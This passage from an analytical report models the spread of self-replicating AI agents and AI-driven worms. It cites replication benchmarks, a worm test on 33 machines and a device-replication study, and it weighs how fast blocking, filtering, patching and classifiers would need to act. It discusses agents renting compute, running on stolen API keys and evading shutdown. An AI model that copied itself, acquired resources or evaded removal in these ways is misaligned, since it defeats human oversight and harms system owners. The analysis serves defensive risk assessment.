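Before Palisade's study, most evaluations tested parts of the process separately. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) identifies four things an agent would need to do: obtain its own weights, install itself on new computers, acquire money or computing power, and keep access to that computing power for long periods. In 2025, *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, tested five leading models on 86 tasks based on these four steps, divided into 20 groups.

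The best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds on 7% of independent attempts would score about 50%. The models could rent cloud machines and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep an installation running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

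That conclusion is now old. AISI later reported that models' success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025 (cited by Air and colleagues). It also reported that no model in its tests had tried to copy itself spontaneously. Palisade measured only whether models can copy themselves when told to.

### Results since May 2026

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) reports tests of an AI worm on a more realistic network. The network was isolated and had 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm worked out an attack for each machine it met. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run, and the longest line of descent in any run was seven generations.

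The worm spread from one machine to about 21 in a week, an average doubling time of about a day and a half, which is some forty times as long as in Palisade's simulator. That average probably understates the worm's early growth, because in a network of 33 machines it soon runs short of new targets. The worm also had to find out which machines were vulnerable and how, while Palisade's agents did this for only one named target at a time. Single attempts to exploit a flaw worked 44% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026), and the worm made up for the failures by running many attempts in parallel.

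The Toronto-led experiment also weakens one limit on Palisade's result, which is that a worm can run on few machines if every copy needs a suitable graphics processor. In the experiment, only some copies ran the model, and copies on weaker machines sent their queries to those. A few powerful machines could therefore support a larger number of copies on ordinary ones. Defenders can exploit this dependence, because a copy that can no longer reach any machine running the model can no longer plan.

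The worm test did share two other limits with Palisade's test. Guan and colleagues had placed a known weakness on every machine, and no defenders intervened. The researchers also left out features that would have helped the worm hide.

Anthropic's 12 October 2026 report on cheap household devices describes replication at the slow end of the range. The researchers connected 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran one AI model across all of them. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second. Anthropic used this speed to estimate that an agent would need 28 to 51 hours to get a small model running on a new device, and 71 to 150 hours for a somewhat larger one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. The researchers describe this as "a doubling time of days".

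No small model completed the whole process in Anthropic's tests. GLM-5.2, a very large open-weight model, reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. However, it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on the devices. Based on past progress, Anthropic projects that a model of about 30 billion parameters could be capable enough to complete the process by the end of 2026.

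Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* asked two outside experts about the report. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, would have guessed that such a result would come in the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey, a co-author of the Mirai study, expects self-replicating models to arrive but points out that the break-in in the report was trivial and the network was emulated. He thinks AI would mainly reduce the human work involved, since Mirai already ran on many kinds of device with some human work for each.

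If every infected device could copy the AI to others, infecting two million devices would take 21 doublings, or about 25 days at 28 hours each. The true time would be longer because several machines have to share a model and many attempts would fail, but weeks or months is a better guess than the 6,300 years or so that Tom's Hardware cites in finding the threat unimpressive. That figure assumes a single agent infects every device, one after another, at 28 hours each.

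### What limits growth

Palisade's agents already knew their target. For an agent that has to look for one, a rough formula for copy time is

copy time = (search time + attempt time) / success rate

if each failure takes as long as a success and sends the agent to look for another machine. With no search, 50 minutes per attempt and a success rate of 33%, the copy time is two and a half hours. Now suppose that one internet address in ten million belongs to a machine that is both vulnerable and powerful enough, and that the agent tries ten addresses a second at random. It needs over eleven days to find one and about five weeks to make one copy. The density is invented, and a catalogue of connected devices would shorten the search a great deal. Still, search could easily matter more than anything Palisade measured.

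The number of usable machines mostly limits how large the population can become, and has much less effect on how soon it becomes a problem. Doubling every 53 minutes, a single copy would fill 10,000 machines in just under 12 hours and 100,000 in under 15. Removing nine-tenths of the machines in advance would cut the final population by nine-tenths but end growth only three hours sooner. It may do more to slow the spread by making the remaining machines take longer to find.

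The number of machines is also a poor measure of what the copies can do. Anthropic estimated that two million cheap devices could run about 133,000 copies of its larger test model, but their combined output would match only about 40 H100 processors. A single data centre with a few hundred H100s could produce more. Air and colleagues expect the supply of usable machines to grow because capable models are getting smaller and more servers have graphics processors.

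An AI that rents computers does not need to search for vulnerable machines. According to Air and colleagues, an A100 GPU costs $1 to $2 an hour and a pair of H100s costs $5 to $8. Anyone with an acceptable means of payment can rent them within minutes, and patching software does not remove this supply. In its 2024 analysis *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, METR, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication by AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

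How fast such agents could multiply depends on their income. In a hypothetical case, a machine costs $1.50 an hour and the provider wants a week's rent, $252, in advance. An agent that earns $2 an hour has 50 cents left after paying its own rent, so it needs three weeks to afford another machine. At $3 an hour it needs one week. At $1.40 it can't cover its own rent, so the population shrinks even if nobody detects it. Honest work might not pay enough once many copies compete for the same jobs.

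Stolen money or credentials would remove that delay. Anthropic's report also considers an agent that runs on a stolen API key, according to TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says*. Such an agent doesn't need to copy weights or find hardware, so it could copy itself in minutes or less. But faster copying also runs up a larger bill, which makes somebody likely to cancel the key sooner.

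## When a response is fast enough to stop growth

Whether copies that run on stolen keys can outpace the cancellations depends on their reproduction number, *R*. This is the average number of new copies each copy makes before somebody removes it.

### Deriving the condition

Two averages are enough to estimate *R*: the copy time, *c*, and the lifetime, *L*, which runs from the moment a copy starts working until a defender removes it. While usable machines are easy to find, each copy makes 1/*c* new copies per hour and defenders remove a share 1/*L* of the copies per hour. The number of copies, *N*, therefore changes at the rate

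dN/dt = (1/c − 1/L) × N

This means exponential growth if *L* is longer than *c*, and exponential decline if it is shorter. A copy that lasts for a time *L* and makes one new copy every *c* has a reproduction number of

R = L / c

so removal stops growth only if *R* is below one. In Crawley and Tanaka's growth equation the same ratio is κp/μ. Their shrinking group of 16 agents had a reproduction number of 0.5.

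If the copy time is one hour and copies last two hours on average, *R* is 2 and the population doubles every 83 minutes. If copies last 61 minutes, the population still grows, but takes about 42 hours to double. If they last 50 minutes, it halves every three and a half hours.

The lifetime has to be a mean, and a few long-lived copies can raise it a great deal. Suppose defenders remove nine copies in ten after ten minutes, and the tenth survives for 20 hours. The median lifetime is ten minutes, but the mean is 2.15 hours, so with a copy time of one hour the population more than doubles each generation, even though most copies never make another. A fast median response therefore isn't enough if defenders keep missing the few copies that do most of the spreading. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured similarly uneven spreading among simulated AI agents that passed malicious content to one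 another. Of the agents infected by time step 30, 43% infected nobody, while the top 20% accounted for 62% of the new infections.

Chance also matters while there are only a few copies. With *R* at 0.5, one copy leads on average to two in total, counting itself, before the line dies out. At 0.9 the average is ten, and at 0.99 it is a hundred. Even with *R* at 2, above the threshold for growth, a single copy has about an even chance of dying out without starting an outbreak, if copying and removal happen at random moments.

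### A check on Code Red

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), simulated defences against a worm like Code Red, and their results allow a check on the formula. They assumed 360,000 vulnerable hosts among the 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible internet addresses. Each infected host tried ten random addresses a second, so it found a vulnerable one after

2³² / (10 × 360,000) ≈ 1,190 seconds

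on average, or about 20 minutes. This is the copy time early in the outbreak, when nearly every vulnerable host is still clean.

One of the defences blocked the addresses of infected hosts. A fixed time after a host was infected, every clean host began to ignore it. The copy kept running but could no longer spread, so for this purpose its lifetime ended then. The formula predicts that blocking will work if the delay is under 20 minutes, and this held in the simulation. With shorter delays, fewer than 1% of the vulnerable hosts had caught the worm after 24 hours in at least 95% of runs. Infections rose steeply once the delay passed 20 minutes.

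Moore and colleagues add that, given unlimited time, any longer delay would let the worm infect every vulnerable host. That overstates their own model. The share that it eventually infects, *z*, satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

because the worm uses up its victims as it spreads. A delay of 30 minutes (*R* = 1.5) would end with 58% of the hosts infected, and a delay of two hours (*R* = 6) with 99.8%.

The real Code Red spread more slowly than the simulated one. Its doubling time of 37 minutes implies a copy time of about 53 minutes, so blocking could have taken that long and still worked. This happens to be almost exactly the time per copy in the Palisade experiment. But the simulation favored defenders by assuming that every clean host received notice of each infection at the same moment.

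### Stopping all copies at once

The other defence was to filter traffic by its content. Once defenders had a pattern that matched the worm's traffic, every host could reject that traffic, whichever machine sent it. With such a filter, as with WannaCry's kill switch, defenders have to meet one deadline for the whole outbreak rather than respond to each new copy. In the simulation, that deadline was two hours.

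The deadline follows from exponential growth. Without removal, one copy becomes e^(t/c) copies after a time *t*, so a defence that stops all of them at once keeps the total below *M* if it takes effect within

t = c × ln M

where ln is the natural logarithm. One per cent of 360,000 hosts is 3,600, whose logarithm is about 8.2. At 20 minutes per copy, that gives 2 hours and 43 minutes. The simulated limit was shorter, probably because Moore and colleagues planned for unlucky runs in which the worm finds several victims early. After four hours without any defence, the worm had infected 55% of the hosts on average, but planning for 95 outbreaks in 100 meant allowing for up to 80%.

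Defenders gain little time by accepting a bigger outbreak, because the time grows only with the logarithm of the outbreak's size. Accepting ten times as many infections would give them only 2.3 more copy times.

A content filter works only if the copies have something in common. If each copy's traffic looked different, defenders would need a new pattern for every infected host, and filtering would work no better than blocking addresses. Air and colleagues saw their agents transfer model weights in four different ways and set up the copies with different file paths and start-up scripts, so a single pattern might miss many copies.

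Faster worms leave defenders much less time. Against a worm that tries 100 addresses a second, blocking has to start within three minutes to keep infections to 10%. Content filtering has to start within 18 minutes, though Moore and colleagues give that figure for a limit of 10% in one place and 1% in another. At 1,000 addresses a second, even content filtering has to start within about two minutes.

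These deadlines assume that every host takes part. When only the 100 best-connected networks used filters, covering about 99% of the paths between vulnerable hosts, a worm trying 100 addresses a second could still reach 18% of the hosts within a day, however quickly the filters were applied. The filters lengthened the copy time roughly ninetyfold, from two minutes to about three hours, but that still allowed more than seven copy times in a day, and filters don't remove existing copies.

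The worm's spread also depends heavily on which networks filter traffic. With the slower worm and a two-hour reaction time, filters around three-quarters of customer networks still let it reach over a quarter of the hosts. Filters at the 40 largest networks kept it below 5%, because those networks carry other networks' traffic as well as their own.

### How many machines must be immune

Defenders can also lower *R* by making machines immune, for instance by patching them. If a share *v* of the otherwise usable machines is immune, and a copy wastes as much time on an immune machine as on a usable one, it makes only *R* × (1 − *v*) new copies. Growth stops when

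v > 1 − 1/R

To stop growth, half the machines must be immune at *R* = 2 and 90% at *R* = 10. Epidemiologists use the same threshold to work out how many people to vaccinate.

Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003), in *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, state the same condition as a theorem from epidemiology. A major outbreak occurs only if the initial number of vulnerable hosts exceeds the removal rate divided by the rate at which an infected host infects any given vulnerable host. They propose raising that threshold by isolating any host that behaves suspiciously and releasing it automatically a few seconds later, before anybody has inspected it.

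They tested the idea on a simulated worm as fast as Slammer, with a copy time of about 14 seconds. Alarms isolated an infected host after five seconds on average, and each isolation lasted ten seconds. By their formulas, this would give defenders about 37 seconds, instead of 14, to remove a copy permanently before growth became possible. Each healthy host had two false alarms a day, which blocked its traffic for a total of 20 seconds. The method gains time with little disruption, though 37 seconds is still too short for a person to respond.

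A cleaned machine that isn't immune can also catch the worm again. The number of copies then levels off where removals balance reinfections, with a fraction 1 − 1/*R* of the usable machines infected. *AgentWorm* (2026) models this for malicious instructions that spread between AI agents, a different threat from copies of a model. Each infected agent contacts five others per cycle, and the attack works 40% to 84% of the time, depending on the language model. If operators clean 5% of the infected agents per cycle, *R* is between 21 and 32, and at least 95% of the agents stay infected. By the same formulas, ending the outbreak would require cleaning two-thirds of the infected agents per cycle with the most resistant model and four-fifths with the least resistant.

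*R* can also fall below one without defenders doing anything. In the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, it fell because few uninfected agents were left. A falling growth rate is therefore weak evidence that the defenders' response is working.

### A worked example for self-copying AI

In the Palisade experiment, a model made three successive copies in about 54 minutes each. Air and colleagues set this speed against a median of ten days for detecting an intruder, from Mandiant's 2024 report. If ten days were the mean lifetime of a copy, the reproduction number would be

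R = 14,400 minutes / 54 minutes ≈ 267

and about 99.6% of the usable machines would have to be immune. Making defenders twice as fast would hardly help. With a lifetime of five days *R* would still be 133, and the population's doubling time would be only about nine seconds longer.

Both inputs only approximate what the formula needs. The ten days are the median time to detection for whole organisations, and removal comes later. The 54 minutes come from a run without failures, in which the agent didn't have to search for its targets. If only one attempt in three succeeded, the copy time would be 2.7 hours and *R* about 89, and defenders would still have to make 98.9% of the machines immune to stop growth.

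Search time changes the result far more. The table keeps the ten-day lifetime and assumes that every attempt succeeds.

| Time to find a usable machine | Copy time | *R* | Share that must be immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 minutes | 267 | 99.6% |
| 1 hour | 1.9 hours | 126 | 99.2% |
| 1 day | 1.04 days | 9.6 | 90% |
| 5 days | 5.04 days | 2.0 | 50% |
| 10 days | 10.04 days | just under 1 | none |
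| 20 days | 20.04 days | 0.5 | none |

If the AI takes 20 days to find a machine, growth fails even if defenders patch nothing and respond no faster. The argument therefore depends mostly on how long finding a machine takes, which nobody has measured.

An agent that tries ten random addresses a second, like the simulated Code Red, gets through roughly 8.6 million in ten days. It would find about one usable machine in that time if there were about 500 among the 4.3 billion addresses. With 5,000, *R* would be almost 10. A 20-day search would imply only about 250 usable machines. There may well be so few, given what the model needs to run, but an agent could try more than ten addresses a second, so it would be unwise to count on the search taking 20 days.

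The immunity figures also favour the defenders, because they assume that the agent spends a full attempt on each immune machine before giving up. If it could recognise a patched machine in one second, it could check about 860,000 machines within the ten days and still have 54 minutes to make a copy. Defenders would then have to leave fewer than one usable machine in 860,000.

The worm that Guan and colleagues tested on 33 machines is a middle case because it did some of its own searching. Its growth over seven days implies a copy time of about 2.3 days. With a ten-day lifetime, *R* would be about 4.4, and 77% of the machines would have to be immune to stop growth. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines per run and copied itself to 20.4, so most of the delay probably came before the copying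 step. The 2.3-day estimate is rough because the planted weaknesses sped the worm up and the shortage of targets slowed it down.

### Patches that race a worm

Immunity also takes time to spread, and the worm keeps growing in the meantime. In *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005) found that the final number of infected machines grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of the infection rate to the patch rate.

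A simplified version shows why. Suppose owners patch clean machines at a constant rate, with a mean wait of *W*, and nobody removes running copies. After a time *t* a share e^(−t/W) of the machines is still open, and the worm's growth slows in proportion. Adding up all the growth that remains, one copy ends as

e^(W/c)

copies, as long as there are enough machines. A wait of five copy times allows about 150 copies and a wait of ten allows 22,000. To keep the total below 1,000, the mean wait must be under 6.9 copy times, or about six hours at 54 minutes per copy.

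Qualys's half-life of 22 days for the first month after a flaw joins CISA's list corresponds to a mean wait of about 32 days for a patch. That is about 850 times as long as a copy time of 54 minutes, so the copies would fill every usable machine long before patching slowed them. If the copy time were 20 days, the same patching would hold the total to about five copies. The outcome here, too, depends mostly on search time.

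Vojnovic and Ganesh were fairly hopeful about automatic patching, provided something limits how fast infected machines can scan. In their model, servers inside each part of the network pass patches on. The patch rate defenders need grows only logarithmically with the number of servers, so a large network is not much harder to protect than a small one. But the later journal version, *On the race of worms, alerts, and patches* (2008), concludes that even "dumb" worms that search at random require very fast patching.

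The way a patch is distributed also affects whether the response is fast enough. In *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, Shakkottai and Srikant compared central patch servers with a system in which each patched machine passes the patch on. They assumed 360,000 hosts and a worm that spreads from each infected host to 1.8 others per hour, which takes about seven hours to reach a large share of them. With a fixed number of servers, about 200,000 hosts were infected after seven hours, even if each server could deliver 300 patches in the time an infected host took to infect another. Clearing the worm took about 25 hours. Fixed servers fall behind because the number of patches they can deliver per hour stays the same as the worm's copies multiply.

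When patched machines distributed the patch, the patch multiplied the way the worm did. If the patch spread twice as fast as the worm, infections peaked at around 1,000 and ended after about five hours. This is the closest of the defences in these models to a natural enemy that breeds.

That result requires a patch to be ready while infections are still few, and infected machines to still accept updates, which machines infected with Conficker did not. *A Hybrid Quarantine Defense*, by Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues, describes a more aggressive idea from earlier work by Toyoizumi and Kara, which is to release "predator" programs that hunt a worm from machine to machine. Toyoizumi and Kara estimated that a few thousand predators could contain a worm like Code Red. But entering machines without their owners' permission is illegal in most countries, whatever the purpose.

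Porras and colleagues instead combined two milder measures in a simulated network of 1,000 machines. Gateways limited how many new machines each machine could contact, and they sent one another warnings when they detected signs of a worm. The combination worked better than either measure alone, because the limits lengthen the copy time and so give the warnings time to arrive. Such limits do little against a program that makes few connections, and an AI agent that looks up its targets in a catalogue might always stay under them.

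### The exposed share over time

A vulnerable machine is in danger only once an exploit for its flaw exists. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modelled how long the software's maker takes to develop a patch, how long owners take to deploy it, and how long attackers take to write an exploit. They fitted these delays to published data, including Li and Paxson's on patch development and Nappa and colleagues' on deployment, in which patching half the machines takes about 100 days.

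The time until a machine has the patch is the sum of the development and deployment delays, so the share of machines patched by day *t* is

F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ f(τ) × G(t − τ) dτ

Here *f*(τ) is the probability density for the patch coming out on day τ, and *G*(t − τ) is the share of owners who install a patch within t − τ days of its release. The formula printed in the paper uses the cumulative share of finished patches instead of *f*. This must be an error, because after a year the formula would give a number well above 100 rather than a share between zero and one. The corrected formula reproduces the published results, so the error seems to be only in the printed equation.

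The exposed share is the share of unpatched machines multiplied by the probability that an exploit exists. It peaks at 41% after 55 days, when about 78% of the machines are unpatched and about 52% of the flaws have an exploit. After a year it is still 8.5%. The model covers only the 22% of flaws whose patches come out after disclosure, and it treats the delays as independent, though attackers and makers may well both act faster on the same flaws.

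Faster deployment helps more than faster patch writing. With Lohn and Jackson's parameters, removing the development delay would lower the exposed share on day 55 from 41% to about 36%, while deploying patches five times as fast would lower it to about 20%. This suggests that AI tools for writing patches would help less than installing patches sooner, at least for a flaw that developers are already working on.

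The problem would be much worse if exploits were written as soon as flaws were disclosed, because every unpatched machine would be exposed from the first day. This no longer seems remote, since *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the worm on the 33-machine network used public advisories to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model's training ended.

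Even the 8.5% would not be low enough to stop growth in the fast case. If a copy wasted a full attempt on every machine that was not exposed, the reproduction number would fall from 267 to about 23.

### The lags in copy times

Dividing the lags from the earlier sections by the copy time makes them easier to judge. The columns below use copy times of 54 minutes (from the Palisade experiment), 2.3 days (implied by the 33-machine test) and 20 days (the assumed length of the search).

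| Lag | At 54 minutes | At 2.3 days | At 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days: half-life of Mirai infections under quarantine | 107 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 14 days: Mandiant's median dwell time for 2025 | 373 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 22 days: half-life of listed flaws in the first month (Qualys) | 587 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 34 days: median time to a fix in open-source projects (Przymus and colleagues) | 907 | 15 | 1.7 |
| 48 days: mean wait for a signature (Oberheide and colleagues) | 1,280 | 21 | 2.4 |
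| 77 weeks: half-life of Conficker infections | 14,400 | 234 | 27 |

Removing copies one by one stops growth only if copies last less than one copy time on average. A half-life understates this average lifetime, by a factor of about 1.4 if copies are removed at a constant rate and by more if some survive much longer than most. A measure that stops all copies at once can come later, but it must still come before the copies fill the usable machines, which takes about nine copy times for 10,000 machines and 14 for a million.

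Every lag in the first column is far longer than both limits. Moore and colleagues thought that even highly motivated specialists would need at least 24 hours to produce and distribute a cure, which is about 27 copy times of 54 minutes. In the last column, most lags would be short enough for a measure that stops all copies, and removal like Mirai's would end growth by itself. In the middle column, a signature that takes 48 days would come too late, but a patch might arrive in time.

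Counting in generations also makes the plant data look closer to the computing data. An annual plant goes through 400 generations in 400 years, and after that long the earliest arrivals in Mitchell and colleagues' data still had 60% fewer recorded pathogens than in Europe. Closing the gap might take a thousand years. For an annual plant that is a thousand generations, the same order of magnitude as the wait for a signature in the first column, but for a tree that needs 25 years to reproduce it is only 40 generations.

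The resemblance is loose because the plant figures reflect the buildup of many diseases, while defenders may need only one good signature. A plant may also leave thousands of seeds in one generation, so equal numbers of generations don't mean equal growth.

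## Whether defences build up or lose their effect against new variants

One good signature would be enough only if it also matched later copies. An invasive species accumulates enemies because the old ones keep feeding on it as new ones arrive. Defences likewise accumulate only if each keeps working while defenders add more.

Suppose each copy makes eight new ones before defenders remove it, and each defence independently blocks half of all copying attempts. Three defences working together lower the reproduction number from 8 to 1. But if each defence stops working when the next is added, only one is ever in effect, and the number stays at 4 however many defenders add. In the worked example with a reproduction number of 267, defenders would need nine such defences working at once to bring it below 1.

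### What each defence acts on

A signature works against one variant of a program, or several that share a pattern. A patch closes one route into a machine, whatever program tries to use it. Other defences, mostly the generalist ones from Section 1, act on a whole class of behaviour. Access limits stop an account or program from doing more than its job requires. Network separation prevents machines in one part of a network from connecting to those in another. Monitoring raises an alarm when activity is unusual.

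| Defence | How long it can last | What makes it obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | As long as attackers use files that match it | A changed file |
| Patch | As long as the repaired software stays in use | Attackers use another flaw, or somebody reinstalls the old version |
| Access limits and network separation | Years, if somebody maintains them | Exceptions that owners grant, and stolen credentials |
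| Monitoring of unusual activity | Until normal activity changes | New habits and software, or so many false alarms that staff ignore them |

A patch loses little of its effect over time. It keeps its flaw closed after attackers have moved to another one, so patches accumulate on a machine. Whether the machine becomes safer depends on how many other flaws remain.

### How long malware files circulate

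Most malware files disappear quickly. Around 2009, the antivirus laboratory PandaLabs was tracking some 37,000 new threats a day, and 52% of them circulated for less than 24 hours, according to eWeek's *Attack Variants Living Shorter Shelf-Lives*. Verizon's 2015 report found that 70 to 90% of malware samples were unique to one organisation, according to *2015 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR)* by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A year later, Verizon reported that 99% of malware fingerprints were seen for 58 seconds or less, in an analysis that included 2.7 million samples from Unit 42. The volume is still high, with Microsoft blocking about 4.5 million new malware attempts a day, according to its *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025).

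The 58-second figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it shows how soon a list of known files goes out of date. A file's fingerprint changes if a single byte does, and a file that turns up only once has a measured lifetime of zero. A well-chosen signature should last longer, because it can match thousands of files with different fingerprints. This is presumably how McAfee's product recognised over half of the samples less than a week old in Oberheide and colleagues' test.

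Defenders can't block every unfamiliar file either. Li, Roundy and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, studied the program files on 100 million computers over a year. Of these files, 94% appeared on only one machine, and among those, harmless files outnumbered malicious ones 80 to 1.

### How fast classifiers lose accuracy

Security companies also use classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to tell malware from harmless software. A classifier can recognise malware nobody has seen before, so it should stay useful longer than a signature. But software changes, so a classifier trained on old files gradually gets worse at judging new ones. Researchers call this concept drift.

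Many published tests overstated how well classifiers detect new malware because they mixed old and new files at random, so a classifier could learn from files newer than the ones it was tested on. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) trained three published classifiers on Android apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. It measured their performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the malware and raises few false alarms. The three classifiers averaged 0.58, 0.32 and 0.64 over the 24 months, although published scores had reached 0.99.

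Ageing explains only part of that gap, because the 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware, far more than in real life. In a fairer comparison, with the same apps and the same share of malware, the classifier that scored 0.58 with the dates in order scored 0.91 when Pendlebury and colleagues mixed the dates.

Retraining recovers much of the loss, but somebody has to label the new apps. When Pendlebury and colleagues labelled all of them every month, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.82, which took 71,988 labels over the two years. Labelling only the 5% that the classifier was least sure about gave 0.78 and took 3,589 labels. At 80 labels a day, an estimate they cite for an average company, labelling every app would take about 900 days of work, and labelling the 5% about 45.

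Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained four types of classifier on those from 2013 and 2014. The type that missed the least malware missed 1.7% of it in those two years, 50.5% in 2016 and 2017, and 64.1% from 2018 on. Results varied greatly from year to year. On another collection of apps, the same type's miss rate rose less, from 22% to 45% within about five years.

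In the LAMDA test, false alarms fell from 2.7% of harmless apps to 1.3%, so the owner of an ageing classifier gets little sign that anything is wrong. The owner can't easily measure missed malware either, because there are generally no reliable labels for the files a classifier processes in use, as *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out. The paper therefore looks for drift in the files themselves.

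Ageing seems to matter much less over a few weeks. *EMBER2024* (2025) tested a classifier on files that first appeared one to twelve weeks after the last file in its training data. The classifier detected 94.5% of the malware while raising false alarms on 1% of the harmless files. It did worse on malware families missing from its training data, and much worse on malware that antivirus products had missed at first. It rated a random malicious file as less suspicious than a random harmless one 0.3% of the time in the ordinary test, and 4.6% of the time when the malware was the kind antivirus products had missed. The 4.6% figure is probably the better guide to how a classifier would do against a new kind of self-copying program.

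### Behaviour changes more slowly than files

Malware authors can change a file without changing what the program does. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detection lasts longer if it relies on behaviour. The researchers used reports on the behaviour of about 50,000 malicious and 41,000 harmless Windows programs in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. An AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, read the reports on malware dating from September 2019 or earlier and wrote about 14,000 detection rules. The researchers kept the 8,648 rules that worked and raised no false alarms on harmless programs from the same period. If only a few rules matched a program, the model also judged whether it was malicious.

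They then compared the rules with a classifier that looks only at the file. The table gives the share of malware each missed.

| | October 2019 | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| File classifier, known families | 3.6% | 15.3% |
| File classifier, new families | 50.3% | 27.0% |
| Behaviour rules, known families | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Behaviour rules, new families | 24.1% | 16.8% |
| New families as a share of all malware | 3.4% | 15.1% |

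Weighted by these shares, the proportion of all malware that the file classifier missed rose from about 5% to 17%, while the proportion the rules missed stayed between 5% and 6%. Saul and colleagues attribute the rules' steadiness to their performance on new families. But by the last month, nearly nine-tenths of the gap between the two came from new variants of families that had been in the training data.

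Gemini's training data may have included information about this malware, as the files are from 2019 and 2020. Saul and colleagues checked this by writing rules from malware first seen in 2026, after the model's training data ended. The rules detected 93.9% of the other 2026 samples, almost the same share as before, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the results. But the samples used to write the rules and those used to test them came from the same few months, so the check can't show that the new rules will last.

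Behaviour rules failed mostly when a program did little in the sandbox, and a sandbox run can take five minutes or more. The rules alone also raised false alarms on 1.6% of harmless programs, or 160 a day for a company that meets 10,000 new harmless programs daily. Trident, which combines the rules, the file classifier and the AI model by majority vote, would raise about three. Its F1 score was 0.975 at both the start and the end of the year, while the file classifier's fell from 0.975 to 0.91.

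### Whether new flaws appear faster than old ones are closed

A patch fixes a flaw permanently, but new flaws may keep appearing. The average number of open flaws on a machine equals the number of new flaws per day multiplied by the average number of days each stays open. For example, if a server's programs have 40 newly published flaws a year and each stays open for 183 days, roughly the mean that Empirical Security reports, the server has about 20 open flaws at any moment. At the same rates, it will still have about 20 a year later, even if the owner installs 40 permanent patches in that time.

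The number of new flaws published each year is also rising. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports that a record 48,185 were added to the public CVE catalogue in 2025, and gives a forecast of about 66,000 for 2026. If the number affecting the server grew in proportion, its owner would have to cut the average wait before patching from 183 days to about 134 to keep the number of unpatched flaws at 20.

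The rise in reported flaws does not necessarily mean that software has become worse. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) found that publications up to April were 46% above forecast, but attributed almost all of the excess to two organisations that had greatly increased their reporting. The 46% also depends on the forecast used. Gamblin used a forecast of 43,757 for the year, while *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) gives a February median of 59,427, and the new forecast is only 11% higher than that. Epoch AI (2026) notes that a large jump in reports coincided with the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April, but warns that reporting practices vary a lot between organisations. Trend Micro says the share of flaws rated critical has roughly halved, so the number of dangerous flaws may not have grown.

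The flaws that AI finds are mostly old mistakes in existing code, which an attacker could also have found. Finding them adds to the known flaws that need patches, and by Anthropic's count far more have been reported than patched. But each patch leaves fewer flaws to find. If AI models find old mistakes faster than programmers make new ones, and maintainers catch up with the repairs, defences could build up until easy flaws become scarce. So far, there is much clearer evidence of the discoveries than of the repairs.

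### An agent that changes its route

An ordinary worm exploits only the few flaws its makers programmed it to use, so one patch can protect most of the machines it would otherwise infect. An AI agent may choose a different flaw on each machine. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested did this, and the varied flaws in the Palisade study allowed it. In Section 4's example, 64% of machines had at least one of 20 unpatched flaws. Patching one of the 20 on every machine would lower that only to 62%.

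No single patch stops such an agent, so the relevant lag is the time defenders take to put in place a defence against the whole class of behaviour. If an access limit is already in place, there is no lag. If defenders first have to notice the agent, the lag is probably at least several times as long as the agent takes to copy itself, judging by Mandiant's median dwell time for human intruders. Agreeing on a new restriction and applying it across an organisation would take longer still.

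Elapsed time may also be a poor measure of how outdated a defence is. Classifiers lost accuracy over months or years because people rewrote malware at that pace. If an agent alters its methods each time it copies itself, a defence could face years' worth of changes in a few days. The tools and instructions around a model can vary even when its weights are copied exactly.

The limited evidence from real AI-assisted malware is less dramatic. Unit 42 analysed 405 samples that use AI and found that most were demonstrations or tests. Only 12 appeared on the machines it protects, and it says its products blocked every sample that reached a customer. One developer, probably with AI help, produced seven versions of a piece of ransomware in six days, and Unit 42 reports that its products detected all seven. So fast variation does not always defeat a general defence. But a security vendor can only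 count the samples that somebody has recognised, and these samples were not self-copying agents.

### Defences that add up

Automatic updates help patches accumulate. A machine that installs every patch within days keeps all the old repairs and has few open flaws at any time. In the server example, cutting the average wait from 183 days to 14 would leave one or two open flaws instead of 20.

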